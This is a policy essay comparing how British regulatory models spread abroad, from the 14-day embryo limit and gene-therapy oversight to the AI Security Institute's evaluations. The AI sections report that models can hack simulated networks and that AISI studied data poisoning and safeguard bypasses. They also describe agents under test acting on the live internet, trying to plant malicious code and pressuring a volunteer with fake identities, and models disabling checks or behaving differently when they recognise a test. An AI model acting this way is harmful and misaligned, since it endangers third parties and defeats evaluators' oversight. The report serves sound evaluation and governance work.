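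When Britain's House of Lords debated the 1990 Act on 4 June 2026, Ruth Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked for a select committee (Hansard, 2026). She also suggested that ministers might get the power to extend the 14-day limit through regulations, the approach Parliament had used for mitochondrial donation. The Bishop of Chelmsford opposed an extension because she thinks an embryo's individuality matters to its moral status. Judith Blake replied for the government that the parliamentary timetable was full and that it would not reform the Act in the current session. On 1 July, the government was still considering changes to fertility regulation (Hansard, *IVF Treatment*, 2026).

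Even if ministers find time for a bill, it might leave the 14-day limit unchanged. In HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, the regulator asked for a legal duty to protect patients and repeated its earlier requests for new powers, but did not mention the limit.

In 2026 the Netherlands changed its embryo law but kept the 14-day limit, which its own advisers wanted to extend. Darroch (2026), in *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*, reports that on 10 November the Dutch senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Until then they could use only embryos left over from IVF. The bill, Eerste Kamer's *Voorstel van wet van de leden Paternotte en Bevers* (2025), describes the old rule as a temporary ban. A hostile article on a right-wing website, Dagelijkse Standaard's *D66 en VVD maken embryo wegwerpproduct* (2026), complains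 that scientists will destroy the embryos after 14 days at most. The Dutch parliament has therefore accepted the creation of embryos for research, the part of the Warnock Report that most countries left out.

The 14-day limit was still gaining legal force abroad in 2021, five years after scientists first came close to it. France had no statutory limit in 2019 but added one of 14 days in its 2021 bioethics law. Another revision of the law is coming, and Willows (2026) asks what it might change in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*.

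### Embryo models

Scientists can also study early development without an embryo, by growing stem cells into structures called embryo models. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, some resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days, but they generally lack the region where the brain develops and the tissues needed for implantation.

Britain has no specific law on embryo models grown from stem cells, which Parliament did not foresee when it limited embryo research to 14 days in 1990. The limit fits these models badly because scientists make them without fertilising an egg, so there is no obvious day from which to count. A model can also start at a stage that resembles an older embryo, so scientists can study something like a day-20 embryo without breaking the 14-day rule.

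In 2024 the research centre Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice for embryo models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code but doubts that it will be enough. It wants Parliament to state that the models are legally distinct from embryos and to ban implanting them in a person or an animal. It also proposes a "regulatory sandbox", in which a regulator would try out rules on real projects before finalising them.

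Australian law makes no such distinction. Its 2002 legislation defines an embryo partly by its potential to develop as far as the primitive streak, however it came into being. In 2021 scientists at Monash University reported that they had made embryo models from reprogrammed skin cells, and the country's embryo licensing committee decided that these counted as embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that this decision has effectively halted the research there. Australia has therefore applied the limit it shares with Britain to models that Britain leaves unregulated, because the two parliaments defined an embryo differently long before anyone made a model.

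Britain could still influence how other countries regulate embryo models. Its voluntary code resembles the Medical Research Council's licensing scheme, which prepared the way for the 1990 Act. But the ISSCR has also issued guidelines on embryo models, so British legislators would start with existing guidance, which Warnock's committee almost entirely lacked.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger and the end of the RAC's reviews

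The HFEA still has its powers. The RAC lost its role in gene therapy in stages, over more than twenty years.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of OTC deficiency, a disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs kept it under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that tested only the safety of a gene therapy and offered him no benefit. The researchers had chosen adults with mild disease because they feared that parents of dying babies could not consent freely. On 13 September doctors infused a high dose of a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the OTC gene into the artery that supplied his liver. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

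The RAC had discussed the trial in December 1995, when it still voted on individual studies. According to a November 1999 New York Times account, the researchers agreed with the committee to put the virus into the bloodstream instead of directly into the liver. The FDA later reversed that decision, reasoning that the virus would reach the liver anyway, and nobody told the RAC. By then NIH was removing the committee's power to approve trials.

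FDA inspectors found that the Pennsylvania team had been slow to report serious side effects in earlier patients and had not disclosed in the consent form that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. In January 2000 the FDA stopped the institute's trials. Researchers also had to report serious side effects to NIH. When NIH asked for overdue reports from trials that used the same type of virus, the total came to 691 serious events, and researchers had reported only 39 of them promptly. Researchers seem to have neglected reporting to NIH, which, unlike the FDA, could not stop their trials.

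Gelsinger's death gave the RAC more to do for a while. From 2000 NIH required the RAC to finish reviewing a trial before researchers enrolled patients, and NIH later set up a database of side effects with the FDA. But each year the FDA gained experience and the RAC saw fewer trials that raised new questions. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine advised NIH to send the RAC only exceptional cases. By 2018 the FDA was handling more than 700 active applications for gene therapy trials, and NIH ended the RAC's reviews the following year.

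The RAC lost influence partly because it had helped make gene therapy familiar enough for an ordinary drug regulator to handle. NIH's complaint about duplication was also fair. But the FDA does not replace the RAC's public meetings, because it generally keeps trial applications confidential. People outside the company and the agency may now learn of an unusual trial only after the first patient has been treated.

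Britain's Gene Therapy Advisory Committee was still reviewing trials after the RAC had stopped. Regulations made in 2004 gave it a formal role as the ethics committee for gene therapy trials, a legal footing that the RAC lacked.

### The American chemicals law and REACH

The United States also regulated industrial chemicals early. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. The European Community introduced its own advance notification requirement in 1979, partly in response, so the American law had some influence at first.

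The law was much weaker on chemicals already in use. About 62,000 stayed on the market without review. To restrict one, the EPA had to prove an unreasonable risk and then choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling it. In 1989 the agency banned most uses of asbestos after ten years of work. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not properly considered milder measures. For the next 25 years the agency did not use that power to ban another chemical already in use.

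The EU took a different approach in 2006 with its regulation on the Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals (REACH). A company must register every chemical that it makes in or imports into the EU in quantities of at least one tonne a year. It must also supply safety data, and the data requirements increase with the quantity.

| | US law, 1976 | REACH, 2006 | US law after reform in 2016 |
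|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already in use | Stay on sale without review | Companies register them, as they do new ones | EPA must review them in order of priority |
| New chemicals | 90 days' notice, with no fixed set of tests | Companies register them with safety data | EPA must reach a finding on each one before production |
| Restrictions | EPA proves the risk and picks the least burdensome remedy | Companies need permission to use the most hazardous listed chemicals | EPA proves the risk but need not pick the least burdensome remedy |

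Pasquier (2022), in *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, recounts how the American government led a diplomatic campaign against REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, before it passed. European officials spent years answering objections in a World Trade Organization committee, which gave the law time to take effect and companies time to begin complying. REACH then became the standard that international chemical companies follow, and a model for laws in Japan, Canada, Turkey, Russia, China, South Korea and Taiwan.

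Pasquier credits the EU with a first-mover advantage, even though the American chemicals law was thirty years older, because the EU was the first large market to require safety data on both old and new chemicals. A company that has prepared a REACH file can reuse much of it in countries that require less data, but notifying the EPA did little to prepare a company for REACH. In product markets, an early regulator seems to keep its lead only until another large market sets stricter requirements.

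Market size and the power to exclude products explain much of this, as Bradford and others had argued. Pasquier argues that political strategy also mattered, because opponents could have stopped the law at several points and the EU brought industry, trade unions and environmental groups into the drafting. His account of the politics is convincing, but one case is not enough to tell how much the strategy mattered by itself.

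In 2016 Congress reformed American chemicals law with votes from both parties, and Pasquier regards REACH as the trigger. Congress also acted because states such as California had begun to write their own rules, and manufacturers preferred one national law to many. Congress did not copy REACH, since American companies still don't have to supply a standard set of safety data for every chemical.

### Whether Britain could lead again

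Few countries still relied on the American law when Congress rewrote it, but many share Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, call the rule "a shining example" of policy made by consensus across disciplines. If Britain extended the limit alone, opponents could point to every country that had kept it, and scientists in those countries might be unable to join the new experiments. People who had accepted embryo research because of the limit could also fairly ask whether the next one would move as soon as scientists reached it.

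There is little evidence that worries about opinion abroad are stopping Britain from extending its 14-day limit on embryo research. No treaty sets the limit, and Blake blamed the parliamentary timetable, not opinion abroad. The HFEA argues that an extension would help Britain keep its position in science. But a shared rule may slow the country that introduced it by removing competition. American regulators loosened their recombinant DNA rules in 1979 partly because European laboratories were already doing experiments that those rules barred. British embryologists do not yet face that kind of pressure from any other country.

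Hamm writes that the world is watching how Britain responds. In the Lords debate, Deech said that other countries had widely admired and copied the HFEA's model. Earlier in the debate, Robert Winston, a fertility doctor and Labour peer, had responded to similar praise by saying of specialists abroad, "They laugh at the idea of the HFEA". Neither is neutral, since Deech ran the authority and Winston described an HFEA inspection so harsh that his closest colleague gave up embryo research. The record fits neither account well, because many countries adopted the limit but very few copied the regulator.

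Other countries would also find a new limit harder to adopt than the old one, because a government that chose 30 days would have to defend experiments that its scientists cannot do now. An extension is closer to mitochondrial donation in that respect. The Nuffield Council's version also requires a regulator that can set and enforce a separate limit for each project. France and the Netherlands could copy it more easily than most countries because they already require advance permission for embryo research.

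The Dutch could also go first, since their advisers proposed a 28-day limit a year before the HFEA did. But their senate approved a different change by only three votes, so a majority for a longer limit is far from certain. Whichever country moves first will give the others results to consider, which Britain could not do in 1990. Before deciding whether to follow, other governments could see what scientists learned between day 14 and day 28, and whether the public still trusted them.

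## AI safety institutes: the spread of the British model

Britain also moved early on artificial intelligence, though its AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers. In April 2023 the government set up a taskforce to examine the most capable AI models. It turned the taskforce into AISI that November, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists similar bodies in eight more countries and the European Union, and Germany is starting another.

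### What AISI does

AISI's best-known work is measuring what new models can do. To measure hacking ability, for example, testers might give a model the usual tools, ask it to break into a computer on a closed network, and record how often it succeeds. hey.paris, an Australian blog, reports that AISI tested more than 30 advanced models in its first two years. Models completed under 9% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025.

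The institute also tests safeguards, the protections developers add to stop a model from giving harmful help. In work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, it found dozens of weaknesses, including new general-purpose ways to bypass the safeguards. With Anthropic it also studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves in response to a trigger.

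AISI passes what it learns to ministers. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from the European think tank CFG, AISI's other tasks include organising the AI summits and an international review of the science.

Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer there to approve it. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. AISI staff found the problem, published an account and set out to change their methods, so other institutes could learn from the failure.

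### The institutes that followed

The table lists the main bodies that other governments set up or named as their safety institutes.

| Place | Date | Parent body | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Testing, research and standards; since 2025, also American competitiveness |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | How to design and run tests; possible standards |
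| European Union | AI Office, May 2024 | European Commission's digital department | Enforcing the AI Act, drafting codes of practice, evaluating models |
| Singapore | Research centre of June 2022, made the safety institute in 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Testing, safe design, tracing AI-made content |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal innovation ministry | Research and testing methods |
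| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Testing and research |
| France | Evaluation centre of July 2024, national institute (INESIA) of January 2025 | National security secretariat and economy ministry | Coordinating existing state laboratories |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Research shared among universities and other partners |
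| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | Monitoring and testing AI, sharing information |
| Germany | Decided June 2026, opened August 2026 | Digital and interior ministries | Assessing advanced models for the government |

Some of these bodies existed before they became safety institutes. Singapore's centre opened more than a year before AISI, so ranking the institutes by founding date would make Singapore the pioneer. The EU's AI Office grew out of plans to enforce the AI Act, and the Commission later gave it the duties of a safety institute. CFG argues that the office is not a true safety institute, because it has the broadest remit in the group and is the only member with regulatory powers.

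In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to hey.paris, its new mission included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

### How much of the form came from Britain

The order of events is not enough to show that the United States copied Britain. Britain's taskforce came first, but NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks three months before that. Both governments were also reacting to ChatGPT and its successors and preparing for the same summit.

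Later institutes have a clearer link to Britain, though partly through international meetings. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to support such institutes and connect them. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statement's description of their role as "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". Because of the "and/or", a large laboratory or a small office that only wrote guidance could meet the description. Signing therefore committed a government to little, and it could give the job to a body it already had.

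Signing the pledge did not determine which countries founded an institute. Of the eleven signatories, Italy is missing from Wählisch's list more than two years later, and Germany did not found its institute until 2026. India and Kenya founded institutes without signing. The other signatories may have signed because they already planned to found an institute, so their high rate of adoption does not prove that the pledge caused it.

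Still, Britain started the series of summits and co-hosted the one in Seoul. It may therefore have spread its model much as the OECD's expert networks spread regulatory impact analysis, by bringing officials together and giving them a common label. Competition probably contributed too. CFG thinks several countries set up institutes because each wanted to shape international AI governance in its own way. It also reports that some AI companies told its researchers they chose to work with AISI because of the quality of its work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that an early start would not have been enough.

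### What Germany took and what it changed

Germany is the best-documented case of borrowing from Britain. Its National Security Council approved an institute on 8 June 2026. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), published the next day, described the new body as modelled on the British one. Pralle and colleagues also say Germany drew inspiration from AISI, and trace the decision to the Seoul pledge.

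The British example shaped proposals from outside government. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, uses AISI's current English name in its title. Most German proposals suggested a yearly budget of 60 to 75 million euros, close to AISI's £66 million.

A rival explanation is that Germany was responding to the release of Claude Mythos. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had warned that the new model could find weaknesses in operating systems, and it delayed the release. The German government had no access to the model at first. AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release, and the research centre CERTAIN wrote in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that this had made the German question more urgent. But German researchers had proposed an institute in October 2025, before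 Mythos, and the Seoul pledge was older still. Mythos therefore explains the timing better than the idea. It also showed German officials something a working institute could do for its government, which makes learning a more plausible route here than emulation alone.

Germany most deliberately copied AISI's lack of regulatory power. The government gave its institute a purely non-regulatory mandate, and Pralle and colleagues count the clear separation from regulation among the reasons for AISI's success. The German institute is to advise ministers, test models and work with similar bodies abroad, while the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act keep their tasks.

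AISI began as what CFG calls a "startup within government", inside the department for science and technology, whereas Germany began with a virtual institution that draws on staff from two existing regulators, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. Both regulators have enforcement powers, and the Federal Network Agency is central to enforcing the AI Act in Germany. The German institute thus has a British-style mandate but shares staff with regulators, which could make companies less willing to show it confidential models. Pralle and colleagues suggest making it a permanent company owned by the federal government. By October 2026 ministers had not chosen a permanent form.

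Germany also plans to widen its initial remit. The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity. A second phase would cover AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and would pass security findings to businesses and civil society. Wählisch reports that some researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted to go further and include privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in hiring and health care. Bitkom preferred the narrower focus on threats to national security.

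Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) confirms that the institute has opened in Berlin under the digital and interior ministries, whereas a single department is responsible for Britain's AISI. Joint responsibility suits a body that covers both safety and security. Its official title, AI Safety and Security Institute, also fits that remit and combines AISI's old name with its new one.

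### Australia's weaker link

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025 and said it would start work in early 2026. According to the announcement, it would "assess the risks of this technology dynamically over time". Early job advertisements listed chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, hacking, and loss of control over AI systems, which are also the main risks that Britain's AISI works on.

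This resemblance is weaker evidence than Germany's. Every government that took part in the summits had heard the same list of dangers, and Australia had joined the group of institutes a year before it announced its own institute. Australia could have taken the list from Britain, another member or the group as a whole. Neither the announcement's stated aim nor the job advertisements show which.

Australia's circumstances also call for a different institute. Britain has Google DeepMind, but no Australian company builds the most advanced models, and the country mostly uses imported ones. hey.paris notes that an Australian institute may have to test models after their release abroad, and suggests that it specialise, for example in how systems handle regional accents, Indigenous names and local regulations. The job advertisements also mentioned information integrity and influence, topics beyond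 weapons and hacking. An exact copy of AISI would be designed for early access to new models, which Australia might not get.

### The International Network

The institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024 and formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but are not separate members, although both belong to the EU. India has an institute but is not a member.

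Commentators disagreed about what the group should do. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wanted members to agree on some safety practices, especially safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. CSIS, a Washington think tank, asked members in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* to explain how the group differed from earlier international initiatives on AI. The Network chose to work on measurement, a narrower subject on which members could help one another most and had the least to negotiate.

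In the first joint testing exercise, in 2024, specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same openly available Meta model on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results, which showed why measurement needed attention. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools and limited supervision. Outside the Network, UK AISI described an agreement with the American institute and the start of joint testing, which later included OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

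In December 2025 members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also announced that Britain would coordinate the Network. The website hey.paris guessed that the new name was meant to keep the Americans involved.

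The order of events is consistent with that guess but does not prove it. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from the American institute's name six months earlier. Britain had already replaced the word with "security" in February 2025, after the new administration revoked President Biden's AI policy. A name that avoids both words suits members whose governments disagree about what their institutes are for.

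China is not a member of the Network. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in February 2025 Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Any norm the Network agrees on therefore lacks the consent of the country with the most leading developers after the United States. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone can download, but they cannot expect Chinese evaluators to use the same methods.

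### The first best-practice document

The Network published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul during a machine-learning conference. It addresses third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and covers tests that a computer marks automatically, often by having another language model grade the answers. It followed a list of agreed practices and open questions that members issued in February, which the American agency NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

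It first asks evaluators to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then choose a test that measures it, check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training. During the test they should keep complete records, including the model's version and settings, and run each question several times. If a model marks the answers, they should check a sample of its marks against human judgement.

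Much of the detail concerns capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A badly worded prompt may make a capable model look weak. But if evaluators rewrite their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions, then report its score on those same questions, they will overstate its ability. The document therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups. Evaluators study a handful closely, adjust their methods on 70 to 80% of the total, and leave the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final test.

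With a test of 200 questions, an evaluator might use four for exploration, 150 for adjustment and 46 for the result. If the model answers half of the 46 correctly, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 36% to 64%. Two models could easily differ by ten points through chance. The document therefore also asks for estimates of uncertainty, treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and gives more weight to the number of questions in each group.

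Evaluators should also read test transcripts, because a model may find the answers online or disable a check instead of solving the problem. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The document recommends that evaluators report any signs of this recognition, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The Network's document does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, all of which are important to the institutes' own work. It also does not cover how to interpret results, including what score should worry a government or delay a release. At Seoul in 2024, governments and companies had promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. The document helps two evaluators measure a model in the same way, but not judge when the model has crossed such a threshold.

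The document is not binding. It tells evaluators what they "should" do, and the Network cannot inspect or punish them. Members promised further guidance after the Seoul meeting, especially on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Whose methods the document contains

Britain coordinates the Network, but the document draws more on American work than on any other member's. It starts from NIST AI 800-2, the American agency's guidance on automated tests, and its three principles for designing a test also follow that text. It recommends a joint paper by CAISI and AISI on reading test records.

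AISI's influence is clearest on elicitation. The document refers readers to AISI's published method for the three-way split of questions, and it uses the term "capability elicitation" where NIST uses "performance optimisation". Other evaluators also use the British term, so the wording alone would prove little, but the reference to AISI's method shows that at least part of the advice came from AISI. Singapore also contributed through its guide to testing applications that use language models.

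Other members have taken on open questions in separate articles. France's covers what to test first when money and time are short, and Singapore's covers testing whole systems instead of models alone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), argues for openness about test methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train on the questions. This division of work looks more like several institutes learning from each other than one country's standard spreading.

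### Inspect

AISI has also given other countries software for testing language models. In May 2024 it released Inspect under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it free of charge. An evaluator with a hundred chemistry questions, for example, can use Inspect to send each one to a model, collect the answers, mark them against a key or with a second model, and record every step. To compare another model, the evaluator changes a setting and runs the same test again. Evaluators can also use more than 100 ready-made tests.

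Inspect can spread more easily than an institution. A laboratory can adopt it without a new law or budget, and avoids the work and mistakes of writing its own program. Laboratories that use Inspect also keep similar records, so each new user makes it more useful to the others.

The evidence on who uses Inspect is weaker than its reputation. hey.paris states that governments, companies and academics around the world use it, but gives no figures or list of users. The Network's document recommends software of this kind and names Inspect as an example, next to Singapore's Moonshot. This is a citation by an international body, but not a fully independent endorsement, because Britain coordinates the Network. It also does not show which of the ten members run their tests on Inspect. Published test results that name the software, or code in which other institutes build on it, would be better evidence.

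Organizations can use Inspect without sharing AISI's views on safety. Users choose the questions, so an institute worried about biological weapons and a company comparing customer-service chatbots can both use it. AISI attached no conditions to the software comparable to those NIH attached to its grants, so it cannot require users to adopt its views.

### No rule to copy

AISI makes no rules. The closest thing to a rule that other governments have taken from it is the principle that the body testing advanced models should not regulate them. Germany wrote this principle into the published design of its institute. The EU rejected it by giving both jobs to the AI Office.

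According to a footnote in the Network's document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show that their results are valid and reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Network recommends similar care in testing, but no law backs its recommendations.

A voluntary practice can later become law, as the 14-day limit did in Britain. A government could likewise require companies to have their models tested by evaluators who follow the Network's methods. The document contains no request for members to do so.

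## Expertise and independence of the AI safety institutes

AISI cannot refuse a licence or cut a grant, so its influence on other governments depends mainly on its expertise and independence. It may know things about the newest models that they cannot find out for themselves, and they may trust it to report its findings even when ministers or companies would rather it did not.

### Staff, money and pay

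The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, as well as large computing resources and priority access to leading models. Its budget of about £66 million a year is big for a body of this kind. Congress allotted up to $10 million to the American institute for 2024, and Canada's 2024 budget promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Each sum is less than £10 million a year, although the American institute can also draw on its parent agency, NIST.

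AISI pays less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Pay is also one reason Pralle and colleagues want Germany's institute to become a state-owned company, which would have more freedom over salaries and spending.

### AISI's tests of hacking ability

Much of the best-known work by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026 used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones.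 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

In July AISI turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use, and users can often remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far such models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. AISI gave two Chinese models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for experts with more than ten years of it. It also ran each model on The Last Ones, generally ten times.

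| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released five months earlier |
| The Last Ones | Got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier | Fell short of Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |
| Cost of one long run on a range | About $46 | About $1.19 |

AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind. It trusts the short tasks more than the ranges because it has many more short tasks. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

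The gap is roughly how long defenders have before people can use today's most advanced hacking abilities without safeguards. If the gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open model would match Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns against that kind of forecast, because nobody knows whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

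The same long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, so any national institute could afford the $850 for ten runs. But smaller institutes would struggle to match the staff who design the networks and the access to closed models.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It imitates a company network with stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether a model can find and use an attack path on its own in such a network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

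GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives its fastest time as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. The model may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. But even 78% would be a very large change from a model that failed every time.

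The test also made the attack easier than it would be in reality. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore measures what the model can do when nobody tries to stop it, and is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version.

### What governments did with the results

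The British government used AISI's work quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had also written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. His office published the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) the next day, when Burnham also told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

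It is harder to trace a foreign government's decision to a particular AISI result. AISI links the April jump in hacking ability to a series of international warnings, but Germany was alarmed about Mythos at least as much because it lacked access to the model as because of anything AISI had measured. The Americans tested GLM-5.2 themselves. Foreign governments have therefore treated AISI's findings mainly as warnings, which are easier to ignore than rules.

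### What outsiders can check

A foreign official who reads that a model broke into a network needs to know whether another tester would get the same result. Other governments could use the HFEA's reviews of mitochondrial donation because the panel published its evidence and reasoning. Outsiders can check some of AISI's results much more fully than others.

The study of open-weight models is the easiest to check, and CAISI has in effect partly checked it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. That gap falls within AISI's range, although CAISI compared general ability and AISI only hacking. Neither government needed the Chinese developer's help, since anyone can download the model.

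AISI also reported that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was between six and ten months. It measured the earlier gap internally and did not publish an analysis at the time, so other researchers can test the 2026 figure but largely have to trust AISI about the trend.

Almost nobody can repeat the Zero Energy test, because it requires AISI's simulated network and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which only OpenAI can supply. AISI has a reason to keep its networks and tasks private. If it published them, developers could train their models on them, and the scores would mean little.

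Companies give AI safety institutes access to unreleased models on condition of confidentiality. These agreements usually cover the model's inner workings, the company's plans and any weaknesses it has not yet fixed. Keeping unfixed weaknesses secret makes sense, because publishing the details of a way around a safeguard would help anyone who wanted to use it. But the secrecy also means that when AISI reports finding dozens of weaknesses, outsiders cannot judge how serious each one was or whether the company fixed it.

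AISI can share its methods more freely than its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. An institute abroad that cannot repeat AISI's test of an OpenAI model can still use Inspect to test another model with its own questions.

### AISI's place in government

Ministers can change AISI without asking Parliament, and they have done so twice. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

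AISI ruled out some subjects when it was renamed, but its research seems to have changed less than one might expect. It still works on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on ways to control systems that do not. It has also published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, a subject not closely related to weapons.

The second change came in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI since its foundation. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it in a new unit there, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In December 2026 AISI's website still described it as part of the old department. The Institute for Government,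 a London think tank, criticised the break-up, arguing that the department's creation had been a rare reorganisation with a clear logic.

AISI, which reports on the dangers of AI, now answers to the same part of government as the AI Taskforce, which promotes the use of AI for growth and public services. The taskforce, led by the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, also directs the government's AI strategy. AISI already had close ties to government AI policy. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons, but she is now AISI's vice-chair and advises the taskforce on security.

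*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, looked at British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions and found that giving a regulator a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can weaken its work on safety without much public benefit. AISI is not a regulator, so the comparison is loose, but it would face similar pressure if a bad test result threatened a deal that ministers wanted.

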